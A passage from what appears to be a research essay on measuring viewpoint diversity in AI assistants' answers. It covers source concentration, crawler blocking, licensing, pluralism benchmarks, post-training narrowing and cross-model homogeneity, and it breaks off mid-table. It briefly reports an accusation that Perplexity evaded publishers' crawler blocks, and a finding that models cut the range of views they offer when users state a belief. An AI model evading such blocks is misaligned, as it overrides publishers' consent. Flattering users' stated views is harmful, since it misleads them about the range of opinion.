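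Zhou and colleagues found that concentration did not come with lower quality. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that scores outlets for factual reporting from 0 (best) to 10 (worst). The average weighted by visits was 2.50 for search and between 1.68 and 2.18 for the AI platforms, and Perplexity was both the most factual and the most concentrated. Aral and colleagues used ratings from the same organisation, but found that AI Overviews cited more low-credibility sources than ordinary search results did. They counted citations instead of visits, and only about a fifth of their domains had a rating. The HHI does not measure source quality, so a regulator that forced Perplexity to spread its links more widely might send people to worse sources.

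### Publishers that block AI companies

Publishers can influence these scores through robots.txt, a file on their websites that tells crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) what they may access. Compliance is voluntary, but the main AI companies have promised to respect the file. By December 2025, 3,224 of the 8,082 sites had at some point blocked at least one of the five AI platforms from retrieving their pages. Newspapers made up about a quarter of the sample but between 47% and 96% of the sites blocking each platform, and most of the blocking sites were rated highly for factual reporting.

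Zhou and colleagues compared visits from Perplexity to sites that blocked its crawler and sites that did not, before and after each block. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. After a site blocked the crawler, its visits from Perplexity fell by an estimated 46% to 48% relative to the comparison group.

Whether blocking raises concentration depends on where the lost visits or citations go. Suppose an assistant gives one outlet 40% of its citations, a second 20% and four others 10% each, for an HHI of 2,400. If the largest outlet withdraws and the others pick up its citations in proportion to their own shares, the HHI falls to 2,222. If the second outlet picks up all of them, the HHI rises to 4,000.

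Zhou and colleagues find something closer to the second case. When blocking rose by 10 percentage points among sites of similar size (weighted by their search traffic), the remaining sites in that group gained about 52% more visits from Perplexity. Large publishers block most often, so other large publishers gain the most. The gain was smaller, about 17%, when sites were grouped by factual quality, and smallest when they were grouped by political slant.

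This second estimate is less reliable than the first. Sites of the same size face almost the same level of blocking in a given month, so if Perplexity was shifting towards large sites for some other reason while blocking spread, that shift would be counted as an effect of blocking. As a check, the researchers assigned sites to size groups at random, and the effect disappeared. This does not rule out another cause, because random grouping would also hide a general shift towards large sites.

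Blocking is not the main cause of Perplexity's concentration. The HHI of its visits rose from about 260 in December 2022, when the data begin, to about 590 at the end of 2025. Over the same period, the sites still open to its crawler, weighted by their 2022 search traffic, became only slightly more concentrated. Zhou and colleagues conclude that most of the concentration comes from how Perplexity selects sources or from what its users want.

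Blocking AI crawlers does not always keep an outlet out of the answers. The BBC blocks Perplexity's crawlers, yet it was the most-cited brand on Perplexity in IPPR's test. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, has accused Perplexity of evading such blocks with undeclared crawlers. Perplexity has said that it respects robots.txt but also works with outside crawlers. In Switzerland, Vogler and colleagues found that the *Aargauer Zeitung* was among ChatGPT's ten most-cited Swiss outlets even though it blocked AI crawlers completely. This is probably because assistants can pick up headlines and short extracts from search engines. The *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, which also blocked the crawlers, had only two citations from both assistants combined.

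### Licensing deals

AI companies also pay some publishers for the use of their journalism. The Guardian has such an agreement with OpenAI and was ChatGPT's leading source in IPPR's test, but the agreement cannot explain why the Guardian had an even larger share on Gemini. The BBC's absence from some tools may matter more, since the Guardian led on the two tools that did not cite the BBC, while the BBC led on the two that did.

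Minici and colleagues have stronger evidence on licensing. They listed 68 outlets with publicly known OpenAI partnerships and found that GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, ranked these outlets higher than other services did and gave them a larger share of its results. The partners' prominence alone can't explain this difference, since any service would favour prominent outlets. But the deals may not have caused it either, because OpenAI may have signed agreements with outlets that its systems already favoured. A better test would track an outlet's share of citations before and after its agreement began, as Zhou and colleagues did with blocking.

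France would be a good place to try this. OpenAI signed an agreement with *Le Monde* in March 2024. *Bis repetita* (Papaevangelou, Rebillard and Smyrnaios) reports that six months later OpenAI had made deals with several major groups abroad but with no other French publisher. *ChatGPT-Generated Audience* (White, 2026), a newsletter, cites an article in *La Revue des médias* saying that *Le Monde* gets a far larger audience from ChatGPT than its French competitors do. The deal may have helped, but *Le Monde* is also one of the country's best-known newspapers.

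IPPR worries that small and local publishers will be shut out because AI companies are less likely to offer them deals. Their exclusion would be hard to see in an HHI. If fifty local papers, each with 0.1% of citations, stopped being cited and their combined 5% went to a hundred equally obscure websites, the index would fall slightly.

### Answers that name no source

Every index of this kind counts citations, so it misses answers that cite nothing. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) gave models from four companies short descriptions of 2,267 Canadian news stories, with web search turned off, and asked what the models knew. For stories that predated the end of a model's training data, 74% of the answers showed at least some knowledge of the events, and 92% of those answers named no source. Knowledge fell sharply for later stories, which suggests that the models had learned about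 the earlier ones in training.

Canadian newspapers probably supplied much of that knowledge, but a model stores no record of which article contributed what. News agencies and Wikipedia cover the same events, and Bridgman and Owen acknowledge that they cannot separate these sources. A researcher could calculate an HHI from the 8% of answers that name a source, but it would describe only those answers, which may be unusual.

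Web search helps, but researchers still have to decide what counts as a citation. Bridgman and Owen asked the same companies' models about 140 recent articles with search turned on. Across the four, 52% of answers linked to at least one Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. Gemini named one in 2% of its answers and ChatGPT in 54%. An index of links could therefore give very different results from an index of named outlets for the same answers. When the researchers asked for sources directly, between 74% and 97% of answers named one, so a test prompt that requests sources will make assistants look more open about their sources than they are in ordinary use. Any published HHI should include the percentage of answers that cited anything and the wording of the prompt.

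Even if AI answers cited all their sources, the concentration of those sources would not measure how many viewpoints the answers express. Suppose a newspaper's report on rent control quotes a tenants' union that wants a cap and an economist who opposes one. If two answers cite only this report, but one recommends a cap and the other recommends leaving the market alone, the HHI of the sources is 10,000 even though the answers disagree. Now suppose ten other answers each cite a different newspaper, but all ten papers printed the same news agency story and every answer recommends a cap. The HHI is then 1,000, although the answers express only one view.

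## The range of views in one assistant's answers

Comparing an assistant's answers with a list of the views people hold is the most reliable way to find out which viewpoints it offers. Suppose a survey finds five views of rent control in a city: 55% of people want to cap increases during a tenancy, 15% would subsidise poorer tenants, 15% would leave the market alone, 10% would cap all rents and 5% want the city to build public housing. Assistant A splits its answers evenly between capping increases and subsidising poorer tenants, while Assistant B splits its answers evenly between capping all rents and building public housing.

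Both assistants have an HHI of 5,000, although B never recommends what most people in the city want. A *coverage score* is the fraction of a stated set of viewpoints that an answer, or a set of answers, represents. It is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 for both assistants, so it shows how much is missing but doesn't distinguish A from B. Weighting each view by the number of people who hold it gives A a score of 0.70 and B a score of 0.15. But A would also score 0.70 if it recommended leaving the market alone instead of subsidies, so a list of the omitted views is needed to show who has been left out.

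### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built a score for how well answers cover a range of views, based on the judgments of people who hold those views. Their test, OvertonBench, is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as reasonable. Fifteen of its 60 questions concern political disputes such as gun control and tariffs, and the rest concern everyday values, such as whether piracy is theft.

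About 1,200 people, chosen to resemble the US population, each answered three questions, which gives roughly 60 people per question. For each question, they wrote a short statement of their view, then read answers from eight models and rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer represented their perspective. Finally, they voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

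An algorithm derives the list of views from the votes, so no researcher has to name them in advance. It groups people who voted alike and treats each group as one viewpoint. To choose the groups, it tries many ways of dividing people and keeps the one that separates them most clearly.

An answer covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4, which means "mostly represented". For each question,

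coverage = viewpoints covered ÷ viewpoints found

and a model's score is its average coverage over the 60 questions. On gun control the algorithm found six viewpoints. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, for a coverage of 0.33. About 66% of the participants belonged to those two groups, so the weighted coverage was 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six.

Overall, the models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, or between 0.43 and 0.53 with weighting. Even someone who read all eight answers to each question would have seen only about 69% of the views. The differences between the models, which date from early 2025 or before, were small. On the unweighted score, only Google's Gemma 3-27B differed reliably from the average, and it did worse.

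The ranking also depends on the questions. On political questions, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 last, but on everyday ones, DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second to last. In a pilot with 100 people and 30 questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had found o4-mini the most pluralistic model overall.

### Viewpoints with a single holder

Some of the published results for individual questions look strange.

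| Question | Model | Viewpoints covered | Participants who hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia as an ally | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 of 8 | 7% |
| Russia as an ally | Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 8 | 86% |
| Gay conversion therapy | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 13 | 82% |

The first two rows are a real version of assistants A and B. Some of the groups were small. The percentages for the Russia question fit a total of 59 participants, so 7% is four people, and each of Claude's four viewpoints was held by one person.

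For the question on conversion therapy, the figures are consistent with 61 participants, and at least 11 of the 13 viewpoints were each held by only one person. The models' coverage ranged from 15% to 38%, but every model would have covered all the remaining viewpoints if those held by only one person had been excluded.

A lone dissenter may well have a distinct view, but someone who votes on ten statements can also look unusual by chance. That one person's rating then decides whether a model has covered a viewpoint. Chance also affects which rare views get onto the list, so the unweighted scores probably exaggerate how much the models leave out. Requiring at least three people per group would reduce the problem without letting the majority decide everything, as it can in the weighted score.

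The larger groups seem to reflect real disagreement, since participants approved 85% of the statements by others in their own group and 49% of those by outsiders. But 49% is high enough to suggest that some groups hold versions of the same view, so the categories problem remains.

The rating rule is also sometimes stricter than the definition it is based on. Poole-Dayan and colleagues define a viewpoint as covered if most of its holders feel represented. If 60% of a group rate an answer 5 and the other 40% rate it 2, most feel fully represented, but the average is 3.8 and the answer fails.

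Any list also reflects the people who supplied it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a benchmark can measure coverage only of the viewpoints its collection process picks up. For OvertonBench, those are the views of English-speaking Americans. A model scores higher when the list lacks views that the model omits. If the survey of rent control had missed two of the views that assistant A omits, A's coverage would have been 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 instead of 0.4.

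### Lists drawn from existing writing

Recruiting 1,200 people is expensive, so other researchers use opinions people have already written down. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,200 Reddit threads about economics, politics and personal disputes. Its method, PluralEval, splits each comment into single points, so a comment that opposes rent caps and supports subsidies would yield two. It then groups matching points and summarises each group as a viewpoint. Finally, a language model judges which of these viewpoints an answer contains.

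Mundada and colleagues found that models covered fewer views when the prompt revealed what the user believed, which is a form of sycophancy. The models also became less accurate at judging public opinion. In one test on personal disputes, GPT-4.1's accuracy at picking the more popular of two opinions fell from 77% to 71% when the prompt included a belief. Coverage scores from neutral questions, such as those in OvertonBench, may therefore be too high for people who state their opinion when they ask.

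One of the paper's peer reviewers objected to its use of Reddit, whose users are disproportionately male. In their reply, Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe the results as specific to Reddit and said that PluralEval would work with other sources.

*Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread*, from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, converts a sample of human responses into embeddings and estimates a boundary around them, so it needs no list of views or preset groups of people. It then measures how often a model's responses fall inside the boundary and how much of the human range they cover. A model that gave the same ordinary response every time would score perfectly on the first measure and very badly on the second. The models tested covered much less of the range than a human-to-human comparison did. Their responses clustered in the centre and mostly missed the edges.

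Comparing models with people helps set a realistic target, since even two samples of people will never match completely. OvertonBench has no such reference point, and nobody knows whether a fair-minded human essayist would score 0.4 or 0.9 on it. But the human comparison uses embeddings, which pick up style as well as views. In one task, Harry Potter fan fiction, the models missed irregular and community-specific ways of writing. A response at the edge of the human range may therefore contain a rare view or just unusual prose.

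### Whether a language model can judge coverage

Human ratings go out of date with each new model, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested an automated judge on the political questions. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written view and ratings of seven answers, and asked it to predict the participant's rating of the eighth. They report that the resulting ranking of models had an average correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order.

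This is much weaker evidence than it sounds. Each test replaced the human ratings for one model and kept them for the other seven, so the two rankings were bound to be similar. If the judge had put the replaced model in a random position every time, the average correlation would still have been about 0.84. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked seventh in the human ratings but first in the judge's.

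The judge's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.66 points on average. The average of the same person's other seven ratings was off by 0.70, so the judge added little to the existing human ratings. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also used the judge to score three newer models on the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, but human ratings are needed to confirm these scores.

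PluralEval's judge has an easier task because it only decides whether an answer contains a stated opinion. In a check of 100 pairs, it agreed with human raters 80% of the time. Mundada and colleagues found that most of its errors were lenient, accepting opinions that were related but subtly different. If the judge accepted 50 of the 100 pairs, up to 20 of those matches could be wrong, so a measured coverage of 0.5 could really be 0.3.

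They argue that comparisons between models are still sound because the judge is lenient with all of them. That holds if the models' answers are equally precise, but a lenient judge accepts more from a vague answer than from a precise one.

*PerSpectra*, a benchmark with 762 stances on 100 controversial topics, tests these skills. Language models overestimated the number of viewpoints in a text and misread concessions. "Rent caps protect sitting tenants, but they discourage building" is an argument against caps, but a judge could mistake the first half for support. Someone who favours caps is unlikely to feel represented by that sentence. OvertonBench avoids this error when it uses human ratings, because the people who hold a view decide whether the answer represents it.

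### Claims and the web-search baseline

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, counted the different claims that models make instead of checking answers against a list. They tested 27 models on 155 topics, including people and events from 12 countries. Each model answered 200 prompts on each topic, many of which were requests such as "write me an essay". Another model split the answers into separate claims, about 70 million in total.

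An algorithm then put two claims in the same group only if each implied the other. Embedding similarity would have been a poor substitute because it can be high even when two claims contradict each other. It is 0.94 for the claims that Claude Shannon is and is not the father of information theory.

Wright and colleagues summarised the groups using the effective number of order 1. They first reduced the samples so that each model's was about equally complete, because a varied model still has many unseen claims after 200 answers. They compared the models with the first 40 Google results for each topic.

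| Source of the claims | Estimated effective number of claims |
|---|---|
| Models alone | 940 |
| Models with retrieved web pages | 1,596 |
| Web search | 3,111 |

Every model scored below the search baseline. Search was 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, which averaged 2,621. Forty web pages usually have many authors who chose their material for different reasons, while one model wrote all 200 answers and kept returning to the same general points. The true gap is probably wider, because the search sample was less complete than the others.

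Models that use retrieval pick up some of the variety of the pages they read, so the benefit depends on those pages. The searches came from the United States, and retrieval helped most with American and general topics. The gain from retrieval was also larger for countries with more varied search results, with a correlation of 0.73. Without retrieval, the models' claims reflected English Wikipedia more than the local-language edition for five of the eight countries compared, and did not reliably reflect the local-language edition more for any of them.

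Larger models made less varied claims. The effective number was about 219 higher for small models than for medium-sized ones, and about 186 lower for large models than for medium-sized ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same material, but did not test this.

Their results also count against the idea that models are steadily narrowing, because variety rose over about three years in every family except Qwen. GPT-5's effective number was more than five times GPT-4o's. When the researchers measured the same answers by average embedding similarity, most of this improvement disappeared, along with the effects of size and retrieval, so a study using only that measure would have missed them.

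However, the number of distinct claims in a text does not show how many viewpoints it presents. A web page that gives the length, height and cost of the Berlin Wall adds three claims and no opinion. A short answer that sets out all five views on rent control might contain only ten claims, while an essay against it could contain hundreds. The search baseline is good evidence that people who rely on models see less varied information, but it does not measure how many positions they see.

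### How post-training narrows answers

Post-training can make some answers rare even if nobody rated them badly. Suppose that before post-training a model recommends renewable energy in 40% of its answers on climate change, nuclear power in 30%, lower consumption in 20% and a different economic system in 10%. If post-training makes recommending renewable energy ten times as likely relative to the other answers, its share rises to 400 ÷ 460 = 87%. The share of answers recommending a different economic system falls from 10% to about 2%.

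Peter and colleagues found a pattern like this when they compared eight families of open models before and after post-training. They gave each model 64 versions of a request for the best climate solution, 50 times each. After post-training, the models mentioned renewable energy far more often and mentioned social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy less often. Before post-training, one Gemma 2 model proposed a transformation of society that treated climate change as a matter of justice. The post-trained version recommended renewable energy and carbon capture.

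The odds that a large post-trained model mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times those for a smaller model without post-training. Peter and colleagues describe this as 45 times more likely, but odds are different from probabilities. If a topic appears in 10% of answers, its odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 45 gives 5 to 1, or 83% of answers. This is still a very large increase, although part of it comes from the difference in size between the models.

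Comparing models of similar size from the same family gives much better evidence that post-training caused the narrowing than comparing unrelated models would. But post-training combines several procedures, and the study does not show which of them was responsible. Post-trained answers were also more concise, which may partly explain why some topics disappeared.

The direction of the shift also varies between models. The newer commercial models in the study mentioned nuclear energy and carbon pricing more often than the smaller post-trained models did, and they left out alternative economic systems even more consistently.

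A second test, on poverty and homelessness, is closer to the rent example. Large post-trained models suggested universal basic income and worker retraining much more often than smaller models without post-training, but the odds that they mentioned reforming landlords' practices were about 22 times lower. A tenant who asks such a model what to do about homelessness may hear little about landlords, even though the model learned plenty about them in its original training.

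Peter and colleagues tried two remedies for the narrowing on climate change. When they asked the commercial models to brainstorm varied solutions before answering, some of the lost topics returned, but alternative economic systems remained rare and clean transport became less common. ClimateGPT, a model trained specifically for climate questions, stayed closer to the original range. Not all of that range is worth keeping, because post-training also removes toxic material.

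### One answer or a hundred

Many tests of variety combine far more answers than one person normally sees.

| Study | What it counts | What it combines |
|---|---|---|
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Viewpoints whose holders feel represented | One answer per question |
| Mundada and colleagues | Viewpoints from Reddit | Several opinions requested in one prompt |
| Wright and colleagues | Distinct claims | 200 answers per topic |
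| Peter and colleagues | Topics | 50 answers per prompt |

Which of two assistants has the higher coverage can depend on how many answers are combined. Suppose one assistant presents the same two of the five views on rent control in every answer, and another picks one of the five at random each time. The first has a coverage of 0.4 however many answers are combined. The second has a coverage of 0.2 for one answer, an average of 0.36 for two and 0.49 for three, and it approaches 1 as more are added. The second assistant therefore presents more views across a population of users, but fewer to anyone who asks only once. Researchers should publish coverage both for one answer and for many, and state how many they combined.

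Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) show in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* how much the prompt matters when a test combines answers. They grouped sentences from human book reviews by the kind of remark each made, then measured what percentage of these groups appeared at least once in a batch of generated reviews. The models wrote under a plain prompt, at a higher temperature, or as a series of invented people.

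| Model | Plain prompt | Higher temperature | Invented people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41% | 52% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 72% | 77% | 98% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 73% | 84% | 76% |

With invented people, Gemini seems to cover almost everything human reviewers said, but it combines those remarks in fewer ways. Majer and colleagues sorted whole reviews into five broad perspectives, according to the combination of remarks each one contained. The human reviews covered 4.9 of the five on average, and Gemini's covered 1.6 even with invented people. Similarly, an assistant could mention every argument about rent control over a hundred answers and recommend the same policy in all of them. It would then score high for its range of arguments but very low for its range of recommendations.

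The figures for invented people also describe what a model can produce, not what it ordinarily gives its users, few of whom ask it to answer as an invented person. PluralEval has the same problem because it measures the opinions a model gives when prompted for several at once, for example ten. One of its peer reviewers objected that people normally receive a single answer to a question. Mundada and colleagues replied, correctly, that some users do ask for a range of opinions. But a developer could raise its model's score by improving its responses to those requests while leaving its ordinary answers as narrow as before.

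## Whether more providers mean more viewpoints

Limits on media ownership are based on the belief that people hear more viewpoints when more companies own the outlets. The hope that competition between AI developers will keep answers varied is based on much the same belief. Research on newspapers and radio only partly supports this belief. Researchers have tested it on AI models mainly by asking for things such as metaphors, slogans and stories, and they disagree about what the resulting similarity scores mean.

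### The steps from owners to viewpoints

The argument for counting owners depends on three claims:

1. Separate owners make their editorial decisions separately.
2. Separate decisions produce different content.
3. Different content includes different viewpoints.

The argument can fail at any of these points. Two independently owned newspapers may leave many decisions to the same news agency. Two owners who study the same readers may each decide to print similar papers. And if one paper covers crime and the other covers schools, they may have few stories in common without disagreeing about anything.

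### Why rivals may copy each other

In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner showed that competing radio stations can offer less variety than a monopoly. Suppose 750 people in a town will listen only to country music and 250 will listen only to talk, and stations with the same format split its listeners equally. If two rival stations both play country, each gets 375 listeners. A station that changed to talk would get only 250, so neither changes, and a quarter of the listeners have nothing to listen to.

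If one company owned both stations, a second country station would only take listeners from its first. The company would gain 250 listeners by switching one station to talk, so the town would get both formats. Competition can have the same effect, but it takes more stations. With three rivals, the third attracts 250 listeners whichever format it picks. A fourth does better with talk, because a quarter of the country audience is about 188 people.

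The result depends on listeners refusing their second choice. If talk fans would accept country music, the monopolist could play country on both stations without losing listeners. Steiner also assumes that the owner cares only about audience size. An owner who wanted to win an election would have little reason to broadcast the other side, however many people wanted to hear it.

AI developers also compete for a mass audience, but they have less reason than radio stations to duplicate each other in this way. A station can broadcast only one programme at a time, whereas an assistant writes a new answer for every user and could serve the 250 as easily as the 750. If models from different developers give the same views, the cause is probably something else, such as how developers train them.

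### Whether slant follows owners or readers

*What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) tested whether owners determine the political slant of American newspapers. Gentzkow and Shapiro compared the news pages of 433 dailies with speeches in Congress in 2005. Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. A newspaper that uses "death tax" more often sounds more Republican, and they combined many such phrases into an index of slant.

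The political views of people in a paper's area explained roughly 20% of the variation in slant. The identity of the owner explained about 4%, too little to distinguish from chance. Papers with the same owner still differed according to their readers' politics. Newspapers might have shaped those politics, so Gentzkow and Shapiro repeated the test using local religiosity, which predicts political views but which newspapers are unlikely to affect. The relationship between readers' politics and slant held.

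If a newspaper's slant follows its readers' politics, two rival papers in a conservative town will both lean right, and a company that owns papers in a conservative town and a liberal one will publish two different slants. Counting owners would then be a poor way to measure variety. But readers and owners together left most of the variation in slant unexplained. The index also gives each paper a single position between left and right, so it does not show how many views the paper carries. The researchers left out opinion pages where they could, although an owner's views may have the most influence there.

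Evidence from Sweden suggests the opposite. In *Ownership and media slant*, Garz and Rickardsson (2023) used a similar comparison with speeches in parliament and found that newspapers with the same owner tended to offer the same mix of slant, rather than matching the preferences of local readers. Jönköping University (2022) warned in a notice about the research that such a strong ownership effect, combined with concentrated ownership, implies little diversity of opinion in local news. ProMarket, an online publication about competition policy, reports that ownership has become more concentrated, with the HHI for Swedish newspaper owners, based on subscription sales, rising from about 1,000 in 2014 to more than 2,500 in 2022.

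Yet further research using the same slant data, covering 130 Swedish newspapers from 2014 to 2019, found more political variety within newspapers that belonged to chains than within those that didn't. The researchers calculated an HHI for each newspaper, using the eight parties in parliament instead of firms. A party's share depended on how closely the newspaper's language resembled that party's speeches. Newspapers in larger chains were slightly more varied than those in smaller ones. Places with three or more newspapers had slightly less variety overall than places with one or two, the reverse of the assumption behind ownership limits.

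The two Swedish findings are compatible because one concerns differences between papers (what ecologists call beta diversity) and the other concerns variety within each paper (alpha diversity). If a chain's ten papers all reflect the eight parties in the same proportions, a reader gets a broad mix of political views from one paper but the same mix from a second.

The chains' advantage was also very small. Their papers scored 0.41 points lower than single-owned ones on a scale from 0 to 100. That gap was more than one standard deviation only because Swedish papers barely differed on this measure. Chains may also have bought papers that were already broad. Research that followed 108 Swedish papers through the mergers of 2014 to 2022 found that quality improved slightly, but that merged papers carried slightly less local news and relied more on articles from other papers with the same owner.

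### Ownership as a safeguard against abuse

The law professor C. Edwin Baker defended ownership limits without assuming that different owners publish different things. In *Media Concentration*, Baker (2002) objected that concentrated ownership distributes power undemocratically, and he presented dispersed ownership as a democratic safeguard. According to a review of his later book, *Media Concentration and Democracy*, Baker thought the power to communicate with the public should be spread equally, much as each citizen has one vote. On this view, a town whose four newspaper owners all print the same opinions is still better off than a town with one owner, because no single person can keep a story out of every paper.

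According to *Does ownership matter* (2026), Baker considered the threat from abusive owners too great to ignore even if there was little evidence of abuse. The average effects that Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated do not remove this threat, because an owner who leaves the newsroom alone for twenty years and then interferes in one close election would hardly show up in data from a single year. *Does ownership matter* also cites some evidence of interference. Martin and McCrain (2019) found that coverage at American television stations moved to the right and became less local after the Sinclair group bought them.

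Baker's argument is a persuasive reason to avoid having only one or two owners, but it does not show how many are enough. It is also hard to weigh against any benefits of larger companies, such as the Swedish chains' broader coverage, because no finding about today's content could count against it.

The argument applies to AI developers too. If one developer slanted its model's answers before an election, people could turn to another, even if the two models had agreed until then. A count of independent developers is therefore worth publishing as a measure of protection against abuse, as long as it isn't presented as a count of viewpoints. The count should exclude companies that run their assistants on another developer's model.

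### Similarity within and between models

Researchers can check whether models from different developers produce different content by giving them all the same request. Jiang and colleagues did this on a large scale with a collection of requests they call Infinity-Chat. They started with questions that real users had put to GPT-4 models, kept short and harmless ones in English, and used another model to pick out the 26,070 with many possible good answers. About 58% ask for creative content, 23% for analysis or interpretation and 15% for ideas, with some requests in more than one category.

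They then put 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. To measure repetition within a model, they averaged the embedding similarity of every pair among the 50 answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

The researchers measured similarity between models by averaging over pairs of answers from different models. The averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the models. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both used phrases such as "sleek, without compromising". In the paper's most striking example, two models produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page, but both were Qwen models from Alibaba, so this is weaker evidence of similarity between developers.

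Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request, selected the 50 most alike and counted the models that had written them. The average was about eight. If every model had its own distinctive answer, it would be one. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the average should also be compared with the number expected if the models were completely interchangeable. In that case, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing, but nobody knows what number truly independent writers would produce.

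### How similar different ideas look

Answers to unrelated requests have an embedding similarity of only about 0.11, which makes 0.8 sound high. Schaeffer and colleagues found, however, that answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The lowest average between models, 0.71, is therefore about what one would expect if the models never shared an idea, and only the higher averages suggest that they sometimes do. The comparison is rough because the two sets of models and requests only partly overlap.

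Schaeffer and colleagues argue that some unexplained similarity remains, citing Jiang and colleagues' finding that 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. This is about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. However, the figure comes from the test of repetition within models, so it is little evidence of whether models from different developers agree.

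Sorting the answers by idea, without using embeddings, gives better evidence of agreement between developers. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted answers to the request for a metaphor about time, using 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers, so both answers would contain it in about 65% of random pairs. It also appeared in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had used. For this request, a user who switched developers would usually get the same metaphor.

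Time was an unusually favourable example, though, because it was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People may be just as predictable, since the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but did not use them as a baseline because they suspected that AI had written most of the answers.

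### Twenty-five measures instead of one

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 18 models on 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. Each model answered each of 279 requests from Infinity-Chat at least 30 times.

They first checked which measures match human judgment. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form, with three ratings per pair. Embedding similarity correlated with the meaning ratings at 0.42. Matching the two answers sentence by sentence, using the same embedding model, raised the correlation to 0.61. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the raters scored it 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 out of 5 for similarity of form.

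To compare measures with different scales, Qiu and colleagues converted each one to a distance, so that larger numbers mean less similar answers. They then calculated a normalised score:

N = (random distance − distance between models) ÷ (random distance − distance within models)

The random distance comes from answers drawn at random from all the models and requests. A score of 1 means that answers from different models are as alike as answers from the same model. A score of 0 means that they are no more alike than random answers. For embedding similarity,

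N = (0.895 − 0.176) ÷ (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.719 ÷ 0.794, or about 0.905

This was the highest of the 25 scores. The score for BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words two texts share, was much lower.

| Measure | Distance within models | Distance between models | Random distance | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
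| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Closing phrases | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words". The scores fit that conclusion, but the high score for embeddings depends heavily on the use of random pairs. Most of those pairs answer different requests, and embedding distance is very sensitive to a change of subject. If the researchers had instead used pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, and those pairs had an average distance of 0.30, the score would have been (0.30 − 0.176) ÷ (0.30 − 0.101), or 0.62.

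The distances can also be compared without random pairs. Answers from different models are then 74% further apart than answers from the same model when measured by embeddings, but only 12% further apart when measured by word overlap, which reverses the order of the two measures. This comparison has its own flaw, because word-overlap distance cannot exceed 1 and is already 0.837 within models. Qiu and colleagues advise reading N as a relative ranking and publish the raw distances next to it.

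### Opposite trends over the same years

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) found that models from different providers are becoming more alike. They tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered the 100 Infinity-Chat requests that Jiang and colleagues had used, and took a psychological test that asks for original uses of everyday objects. They grouped the models into nine periods by release date and measured the embedding distance between models from different providers within each period.

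The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the test of unusual uses. On Infinity-Chat it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, mostly since 2025. The researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time choosing one model at random to represent each family in each period. They found a decline every time, so the trend doesn't depend on which models represent a family. It could depend on the embedding model, since they used only one.

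Patel and colleagues collected one answer per model for each request, which makes their trend hard to interpret. The average embedding distance between two models' answers depends on how much each model's own answers vary and on how far apart the models' typical answers are. In the figures from Qiu and colleagues, variation within models accounts for 0.101 of the average distance of 0.176, and the gap between models accounts for the other 0.075. If every model became more repetitive and the variation within models fell to 0.083, the average distance would fall by 10% even though the models' typical answers were no closer together. A researcher with only one answer from each model per request cannot distinguish this fall from real convergence.

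Models seem to have become more repetitive, but also less like each other. Qiu and colleagues compared 15 open-weight models from five families, one from each family in each year from 2024 to 2026. Distances between outputs of the same model changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17 of them. Distances between different models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of them.

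| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | −10.0% |
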